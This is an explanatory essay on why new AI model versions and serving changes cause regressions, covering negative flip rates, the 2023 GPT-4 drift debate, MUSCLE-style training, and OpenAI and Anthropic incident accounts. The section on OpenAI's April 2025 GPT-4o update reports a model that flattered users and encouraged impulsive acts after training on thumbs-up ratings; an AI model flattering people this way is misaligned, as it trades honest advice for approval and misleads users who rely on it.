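The agent's search index has a weakness similar to the mismatch between upper and lower case. Many search tools use an embedding model to turn each document and query into a row of numbers, then look for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. The GDELT Project's *AI in Production* points out that an updated embedding model produces completely different numbers, so a company must reprocess its entire archive when a vendor withdraws the old model. If the office agent's owners updated the model for queries but forgot the stored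 documents, the search could return largely irrelevant results without an error. The owners could prevent this by storing the embedding model's version with the index and rejecting queries embedded with any other version.

Schema checks also work for the structured parts of an agent, such as the replies from its tools. They are less useful for free text, where the meaning may change while the format stays the same. If the finance department starts reporting revenue in thousands, the extracted figure still passes the check because it is a valid number with the right currency. Comparing it with the previous quarter's figure would show an apparent fall of about 99.9%.

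## How often does a new model version fail tasks the old one passed?

Companies seldom retrain the language model inside an agent, but the model's vendor regularly replaces it with a newer version. Researchers who compare versions call a regression a negative flip and a gain a positive flip. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all tasks that go from right to wrong:

NFR = (tasks the old version passes and the new version fails) / (all tasks)

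In published comparisons, the rate ranges from about 2% to more than a third. It depends on how much the model changed and on the prompt, and it can be high even when the average score improves.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The office agent whose passes rose from 80 to 82 out of 100 had eight regressions, so its negative flip rate was 8%.

The negative flip rate comes from image classification. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are losses, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no change in accuracy. Even switching from AlexNet, an early network, to a far more accurate one produced a rate of 3%.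 Ordinary training lowers the average error without favouring the images that an earlier network got right.

If the two copies' mistakes were unrelated, the rate would be the old accuracy times the new error rate, or 0.783 × 0.217 = 17%. The actual 5.2% is about 31% of that. Yan and colleagues call this ratio the relative negative flip rate. It allows a fairer comparison between updates with different accuracies.

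A new version of a language model can score higher overall and still fail many questions the old one answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, rose by 2.1 points. Of the 3,000 questions, 365 flipped from right to wrong and about 428 from wrong to right. The negative flip rate, meaning the share of all questions that flipped from right to wrong, was therefore 12.2%. Sheng and Lu report 29.3% because they divide by the 1,245 questions that the old version answered correctly. Their figure is closer to what a user notices, but rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

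Each model answered each question only once, so some of these flips could be chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two of the same pairs of models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, and counted a change only if it was larger than random variation would explain. The results imply that Llama 3.1 did reliably worse than Llama 3 on about 9% of the questions, and Qwen3 did reliably worse than Qwen2.5 on about 13%. Sheng and Lu's single runs give similar figures of 9.2% and 12.2%, so most flips on this scale are real.

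Errors that cancel out may partly explain the close match, because a single run is poor at showing which questions changed. In Cacioli's data, a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. The losses also differed by subject, with Llama getting worse at physics and Qwen at law. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASPER* for looking at groups of related test cases, because one failed case reveals little and the overall average hides which behaviour has changed.

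### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In its most widely quoted test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

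However, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed, and that neither version could test for primes.

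Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. The June version scored 51.1%, about what it would have scored by always answering "no". The March version scored 84.0%, far more than it would have scored by always answering "yes". The choice of composites probably explains why the two tests gave different results. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. A model that checks for factors below 30 and answers "prime" when it finds none would score about 97% on Chen and colleagues' expanded test but get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong.

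When the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, the March version checked for small factors, such as 5 for 9,175. Without the instruction, its accuracy was only 59.6%. With it, the March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version did not follow the instruction and gave answers of about four characters.

A second mathematics task shows the same pattern. GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, which takes many small steps of arithmetic. In the June version, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction but rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, without it. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning.

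In the programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the answer invalid as a program. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version passed 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming.

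Formatting also affected the one agent in the study, which searched Wikipedia to answer questions. With GPT-4, its success rate rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the harness could not parse it because the model had not used the required format.

Chen and colleagues showed that a hosted model could change enough in three months to break software built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the original tests gave no evidence of lost ability, but agreed that such changes make it hard to build reliable products. In a talk that October (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), they summed up the finding as a need for slightly different prompts. The programming results support this, but the prime-number tests leave open whether the June version could still check if a number was prime, because it gave one-word answers even when asked to reason.

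### Three things that users call "worse"

A model has lost an ability if it can no longer do a task under any reasonable prompt. If the office agent's new model misreads scanned tables no matter how clearly the skill describes them, the agent's owners need another model or another tool.

Often the model can still do the task but its default behaviour has changed. Examples are GPT-4's shorter answers and the flattery that an April 2025 update introduced in GPT-4o. A new instruction may be enough to restore the old behaviour.

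A prompt or skill may also work less well with a new model because its author wrote it around an earlier version's behavior. Suppose the old model tended to skip checks, so the author wrote the extraction skill to reject any figure the model can't confirm twice. A new model that follows instructions more closely may then reject correct figures. Removing the instruction fixes this, and the new model may well be better than the old one at everything the skill requires.

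To tell these cases apart, an engineer can rewrite the prompt, clean up the output format and rerun the failed tasks several times. If the tasks then succeed, the model still has the ability. If they keep failing, the model may have lost the ability, or a better prompt might still bring it out.

### Fine-tuning, merging and new releases

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) measured how several kinds of model change affect the Python code that models write. Each model wrote ten programs per task for 164 short algorithmic tasks (HumanEval+) and 1,140 more practical ones (BigCodeBench). Unit tests checked whether the programs were correct, and other tools checked for syntax errors, missing imports and slow execution. Some changes involved merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with HumanEval+ first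 and BigCodeBench second.

| Change | Correct programs | Programs with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | +2.0 / +3.4 | +12.9 / +0.7 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | −18.7 / +6.7 | +9.0 / +30.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on Kotlin | +14.9 / +9.3 | +1.0 / +3.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged with coding models | +26.0 / +2.0 | −1.2 / −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | +4.2 / −12.2 | +0.1 / +2.6 |
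| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | +3.5 / +11.4 | −0.6 / +0.3 |

Fine-tuning on Kotlin made both models more likely to write invalid Python, even though more of their programs were correct overall. Merging CodeLlama with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, reduced correctness on the algorithmic tasks by 18.7 points, but merging DeepSeek-Coder with other coding models improved it.

Most surprisingly, GPT-4o lost 12.2 points on BigCodeBench. The share of programs with missing imports or declarations rose by 51.6 points in the same comparison, which probably explains much of the loss. A missing import often takes only one line to fix, so a clearer prompt might have fixed many of these programs, but Abbassi and colleagues used only the benchmark's default prompt.

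They also report an 80% regression in execution time for GPT-4o-mini. This figure is the share of HumanEval+ tasks on which its programs ran measurably slower, not the size of the slowdown. Identical programs sometimes had different running times in these tests, so measurement noise may explain some of the difference.

All these figures are net changes, and *ReCatcher* doesn't count negative flips.

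### Prompts that outlast their model

The most recent evidence comes from *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026), which kept two prompts fixed while changing the model, with versions as recent as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it matched a human's. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for the grade directly. The other, EXAM, asks the model to rate how well the passage answers a list of questions about the topic, and those ratings determine the grade.

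When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the negative flip rate was 28.0% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the grades that the old model got right, but their accuracy figures make sense only if the rates are shares of all grades. That would mean GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the UMBRELA grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right. On one of the two datasets, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with UMBRELA but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with EXAM. Since the passages were the same, the new model could probably still judge relevance but was less suited to the UMBRELA prompt.

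A small open model had an even larger drop in accuracy. With EXAM on the second dataset, accuracy fell from 55.3% for Qwen2.5 to 19.3% for Qwen3, so at least 36% of the grades must have changed from right to wrong. It rose to 69.0% for Qwen3.5.

Minor updates caused fewer flips. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a negative flip rate of 2.3% with UMBRELA. Some of those flips may be due to chance. Average accuracy hardly varied when the team repeated some runs, but individual grades can change without changing the average.

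Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning behind old and new grades within the Gemini Flash family. With UMBRELA, the most common fault was giving one detail too much weight (31.3% of flips). With EXAM, it was grading slightly relevant passages as irrelevant (33.3%), a stricter threshold that amounts to a change in default behaviour. In another 18.3% of EXAM flips, the final score was an error because it contradicted the model's own reasoning. The researchers checked only 50 of these classifications themselves.

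These results also matter to companies that use a language model to grade their agent's work. If the grading model changes, the agent's score can fall even though the agent works as before.

For agents that carry out long tasks, published comparisons mostly give net scores. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports results for two programming agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, before and after an upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. One agent, mini-SWE-agent, went from 76.8% to 75.6%, a net loss of six tasks that could easily be chance. The other, Live-SWE-agent, went from 78.0% to 71.2%, a net loss of 34 tasks. The larger loss points to a poor fit between the new model and that agent's prompts or harness, because a model that was simply worse at repairing software should have lowered both scores by similar amounts. The evidence is limited because the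 earlier score for Live-SWE-agent comes partly from another team's runs, and *AgentSPEX* promotes a competing way to build agents.

Prompts don't always need rewriting for a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite, which comes from a different vendor. The old prompt worked well on the new model, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. With some rewritten prompts, the model made fewer errors on the team's own test set only because it declined to answer more often, and its accuracy fell on a second test set.

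Finding the prompts that need changes can take longer than changing them. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio spent a couple of months on its first move to a new model. A fixed procedure cut later moves to a couple of weeks. Engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite only the prompts that fail, then run regression tests on the current workload. If those reveal another failure, they add it to the test set and start again.

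### Training a new version to keep old successes

A developer can also reduce flips while training the new model. The simplest approach is to make the new model imitate the old one, but it would then copy the old mistakes too. Yan and colleagues therefore give more weight to the examples that the old model got right. Their method, focal distillation, adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

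Σ_i (α + β · c_i) · ½‖z_new,i − z_old,i‖²

Here z_new,i and z_old,i are the two models' raw output scores for image i, and c_i is 1 if the old model labelled the image correctly and 0 otherwise. If α is 1 and β is 5, for example, a given difference between the scores counts six times as much on an image the old model got right as on one it got wrong.

When the old and new networks were of the same kind, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the new network's error rate from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters. *ELODI* (2022) aims for the same reduction in flips with a single network.

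*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, adapted the idea to language models. In its scenario, a company trains a small set of added weights for its own task and trains a new set whenever the underlying model changes. Flips occurred even though the training procedure stayed the same. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong (the negative flip rate).

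*MUSCLE* starts from the new version's added weights and trains them further to minimize

L = (1/n) Σ_i [ m_i · D_KL(p_old,i ‖ p_i) + (1 − m_i) · D_KL(p_new,i ‖ p_i) ]

For each of the n tokens in the training text, p_i holds the next-token probabilities from the model in training, and p_old,i and p_new,i hold those from the finished old and new versions. D_KL is the same divergence that rehearsal uses in reinforcement learning. The switch m_i is 1 if the model in training predicts the wrong token and 0 if it predicts the right one, so the model learns from the old version where it is currently wrong and stays close to the new version elsewhere.

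On HellaSwag, this cut the negative flip rate by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, leaving fewer errors that could be negative flips. If the relative negative flip rate had stayed the same, the higher accuracy would have lowered the negative flip rate to about 7.8%. By this estimate, around 60% of the reduction came from better accuracy and the rest from closer agreement with the old version's successes.

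*MUSCLE* helps little when the new version is much stronger than the old one. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3.41% to 30.02% with ordinary training. Using *MUSCLE* to train the new model to imitate its much weaker predecessor held accuracy to 26.99%, and the negative flip rate was 1.97%, compared with 2.01% under ordinary training.

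*MUSCLE* also requires access to both models' weights, so a company that uses a commercial model through an online service can't apply it, although the vendor could do something similar before release. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change how the model divides text into tokens.

Until the vendor retires the old version, a company can send it the requests most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three updates, each on a different benchmark. They estimated the risk from changes in the models' probabilities, which most commercial services don't fully expose. In the best case, a programming test, this prevented 29.4% of the negative flips and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, accuracy stayed the same or fell by 0.3 points, because the old version also failed some requests that the new one would have got right.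 Sheng and Lu chose the risk measures after seeing the results, so a company should expect less benefit in practice.

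## Why did AI companies' own tests miss regressions that users noticed?

When a vendor announces a new model version, its customers know when to rerun their tests. But vendors also change models, servers and harnesses without a new version name, and customers may learn of these changes only through their effects. Three times in 2025 and 2026, users complained that a product from OpenAI or Anthropic had got worse, and the company later confirmed that it had.

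Both companies test heavily. Most of the faults got through because they appeared only in conditions that the tests didn't include, such as a session left idle for over an hour, or because no test measured the quality that declined. But in two cases the company saw a problem in its own testing before release and judged it acceptable. The fullest accounts of all three incidents come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check them against internal records.

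### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest answers. When a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

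The update changed the model's behaviour, though its scores in mathematics or programming may not have fallen. It still caused a regression, because giving an honest opinion is one of the model's tasks. A reporter for Fortune (2025) received such lavish praise for an outline that they began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell them an idea was second-rate. Suppose someone asks the office agent whether a draft budget is realistic, and the new model praises the draft where the old one would have pointed out an inflated revenue forecast. A request that used to succeed now fails, with no error message.

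OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. The April update included adjustments for user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial on its own. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals that carry different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

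OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights, but a hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless individually can cause a regression together. Suppose an honest answer to a weak business plan earns 0.25 more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three adjustments cuts this lead by 0.10. With any one or two of them, training still favours the honest answer. With all three, the flattering answer earns 0.05 more, and training makes it more likely. An engineer who tested each adjustment separately would find that the honest answer still earned more reward.

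### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these focused on harm caused by malicious users.

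The company then ran an A/B test of several candidate versions, giving each to a different group of users and comparing the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily.

A larger A/B test would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. The test's measures included thumbs ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve, so the test was not an independent check on that training. Flattery may raise these ratings even as it makes the advice worse.

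The only warning came from people who talked to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the measured results were good, which it now calls the wrong decision.

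### The rollback and the version behind it

Users complained as soon as the GPT-4o update reached them. OpenAI monitored their feedback and its internal signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without replacing the model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

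The restored version, called GG and dating from late March, had a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the regression began with GG, OpenAI took about a month to recognise it, not two days.

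In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account, it said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

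GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating, and outside researchers found it safer in conversations about mental health. But the commercial pressure remained, and in October the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A team with that target still has a reason to trust the kind of measurement it wrongly relied on in April.

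### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's incident of August and September 2025 began in the serving software. The company runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims to give users answers of the same quality on all three. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wonders whether this flexibility is worth slower development and a worse customer experience.

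From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, infers that these were separate machines for very long inputs of up to a million tokens. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share grew from 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again on the next request.

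A small share of faulty requests can affect many users while barely changing the average success rate. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If 0.8% of sessions went wrong at random, a user with 40 sessions would have a 27% chance of at least one bad one (1 − 0.992⁴⁰). If misrouted requests succeeded 20 percentage points less often, overall success would fall by only 0.16 points at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour, when the rate was 16%. An evaluation that didn't go through the router would show no drop.

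On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers began to cause errors while the model was generating text. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some answers contained odd characters or broken code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in the step that chooses each token. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A common method, top-k sampling, keeps the k most probable tokens and picks one at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Finding the exact top k among many thousands of tokens takes time, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate search. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, contained a dormant bug that made this search give wrong results on TPUs.

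Suppose the office agent is copying a revenue figure whose next digit is 7, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to 7, 6% to 1 and 4% to 4. If the search drops the 7, the software chooses between the other two digits, writing 1 with 60% probability and 4 with 40%. Either way, the agent enters a wrong figure, even though the model strongly favoured the right digit.

InfoQ reports that the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates what appears to be the same fault from 26 August to 5 September, and lists some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 as also affected.

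### Why Anthropic's evaluations showed little

By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Many suspected that Anthropic was throttling the models to save money or had quietly replaced them. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, found the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, and published a technical report on 17 September. It thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs, and said it never reduces quality because of demand.

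Anthropic explained the delay by saying that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). For instance, a programming agent that writes a stray character into a file may see the resulting error, remove the character and pass the final test. The run then counts as a success, even though the user saw the mistake and waited longer for the result.

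Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They restrict when engineers can read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the failures they needed to reproduce. The reports they had were confusing because three faults were producing different symptoms on different chips at different rates.

The model weights hadn't changed, so the incident fits what Todd Underwood argued in 2021 about where a stable model's quality problems come from. Underwood was Anthropic's head of reliability by the time of the incident.

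Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company was relying on still more evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug printed results for someone to read but did not fail automatically when they were wrong.

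Hearn's criticism is valid for the compiler fault. An automated test could run the fast search and an exact search on the same probabilities and fail if they disagreed too much, without asking a model to solve any problems. That test would not have caught the misrouting, which needed a check on where requests were going. Kellogg appreciated the details that Anthropic released but thought they felt like the "minimum level of transparency".

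### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's next incident, in March and April 2026, involved the harness and prompts of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces users' complaints to three changes, which also affected its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building other agents) and its Cowork product. The API, through which other companies' software calls the models directly, was unaffected. If the office agent's owners had built it with the toolkit, it might have got worse, while a similar agent that called the same model through the API would not have.

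Anthropic made one of these changes openly. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning generally gives better results, but takes longer and uses more of a customer's allowance. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default on 4 March and explained the change in a message inside the program.

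Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. The company reversed its decision on 7 April, after 34 days. In this case the tests had measured the loss correctly, but the company had misjudged how much customers would mind.

#### Losing the reasons for earlier steps

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old sessions cheaper to resume. An agent sends its whole conversation to the model again at every turn. The servers keep a cache, a temporary store of text they have already processed, and delete it after a period without activity. A user who returns after more than an hour therefore pays for the servers to process everything again. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, where one new message could use up a significant part of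 a customer's allowance.

Claude Code was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when the user returned, to give the servers less text to process. Instead, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was still working with a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current task.

For example, the office agent might find two revenue columns in a report and decide to use the one for the current year. The user returns from lunch and asks for three more figures. With such a bug, the agent can still see which cells it filled in, but not why it chose that column, so it may use the other one for the next figure. Users of Claude Code reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The text also kept changing, so the servers could not reuse their cache, and Anthropic believes this is why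 some customers reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who starts a fresh session for each task would never see it. An unrelated experiment that ran only inside the company also made the bug hard to reproduce, as did an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

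Afterwards, Anthropic asked its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug, and the models were told to review the code that caused it, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a review would catch an unknown fault.

#### A limit on words

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company tested the new prompt for several weeks, found no regressions and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

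While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic restored the earlier prompt on 20 April. The instruction may have lowered performance because models work through problems partly in their visible text. GPT-4 lost accuracy in a similar way in 2023, when it stopped writing out its steps.

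Anthropic doesn't state how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks the affected one contained, and a drop this small can take thousands of runs to distinguish from chance. If it ran 20 evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, we should expect one alarm even from a harmless prompt. Chance is less likely because the same evaluation fell for both models, though the models may share the same noisy tasks. Removing the instruction was still a reasonable precaution, since the only downside was some extra words.

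Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep testing individual lines of the prompt. It will test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer, then release them gradually. More of its staff will use the public build instead of a version for testing new features. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation on 23 April, when it published its account.

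### How complete was Anthropic's explanation?

Many users objected to how long Anthropic took to admit a problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Some customers said the company had "gaslit" them. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to its report, which appeared 50 days after the first change.

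Some people also still suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power, since every change it gave as an explanation was meant to reduce delay or output. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one commenter suspects that the company cleared old reasoning to save money and that "latency" was an excuse. Anthropic's account of the caching change mentions customers' costs as well as delay. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said that it never intentionally degrades its models. The suspicion and the denial could both be true, because a company can damage quality by accident while trying to save computing power.

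The most detailed outside evidence is Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, published on GitHub. Laurenzo found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. She also estimated that its reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later identified.

Cherny, replying on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed part of the analysis. He said Claude Code had stopped storing visible reasoning in users' local records in February, so anyone auditing those records could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also confirmed that the default had changed on 9 February to let Opus 4.6 adjust the length of its own reasoning. A commenter who identified as the report's author replied that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with load and running it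 at about a tenth of its earlier depth. Nobody outside the company could measure this directly, because the reasoning was hidden.

A later exchange gives some evidence that Anthropic's list of causes was incomplete. A user sent in five sessions with poor results, and Cherny, again posting as bcherny, found that all of them had run at high effort. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning off the feature that let the model decide how long to think. One person reported a large improvement, but the user who had sent the sessions still got poor results. Anthropic's published account doesn't list this feature as a cause. Five sessions chosen because they went badly can't show how common the problem was, but they do show that the changed default didn't fully explain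 the poor results in them.

Other criticisms have weaker support. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan reports that the team tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but doesn't explain how it combined these into a single figure or how many tasks it covered. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found the word limits still in place after Anthropic had supposedly removed them. The user got better results with a script written to counteract the limits, which InfoQ takes as confirmation that they did harm. But the script intervened before every edit to prevent several kinds of careless work, so it might have improved the results with any prompt.

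InfoQ's commenters also pointed out that Claude Code sometimes hands part of a task to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. Anthropic's account doesn't mention this problem. Someone working at the keyboard may notice the poorer result and correct it, but one commenter noted that in an automated workflow, users may not discover it until "3 tasks downstream".

### Seven faults compared

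The three incidents involved seven separate faults, in almost every kind of component that an agent's owner might not control.

| Fault | What changed | Who was affected | Duration | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Model weights | Users of ChatGPT's default model | About 5 days | No sycophancy test, and users rewarded flattery |
| Misrouting | Request routing | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 days | Rare at first, and evaluations showed little |
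| Corrupted output | Server settings | Some requests on TPUs | 3 to 8 days | The model often recovered from single errors |
| Wrong token selection | Compiled serving code | Some requests, mainly to Haiku 3.5 | Almost 2 weeks | No automated test of the search, apparently |
| Lower effort | Default setting | Most Claude Code users | 34 days | Anthropic accepted a small measured loss |
| Lost reasoning | Harness | Sessions idle for over an hour | 15 days | Tests did not reproduce long idle sessions |
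| Word limit | System prompt | Claude Code users | 4 days | The first set of evaluations was too narrow |

The durations run from release to repair, so they include time spent on the repair after a fault was noticed. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy two days after it finished releasing the update. By then the change was reaching everyone, and anybody could see it in a single answer. The misrouting affected a small share of traffic for more than three weeks, and complaints became widespread around the time that share rose. This suggests that user reports are a poor defence against a fault that affects one request in a hundred, even if they work well for one that affects everybody.

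The decline in Claude Code was easier to notice than to explain. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, when only the effort setting had changed. By the time it restored that setting, the caching bug had been present for twelve days, so some users would have seen no improvement. From 4 March to 20 April, the product was free of all three faults for only six days, between 10 and 16 April. Anthropic says the overlapping changes looked like broad, inconsistent degradation and were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

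A fault with a single recent cause can be much quicker to remove. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, reported that a different harness problem began on 26 January 2026 and that the team rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as they found it.

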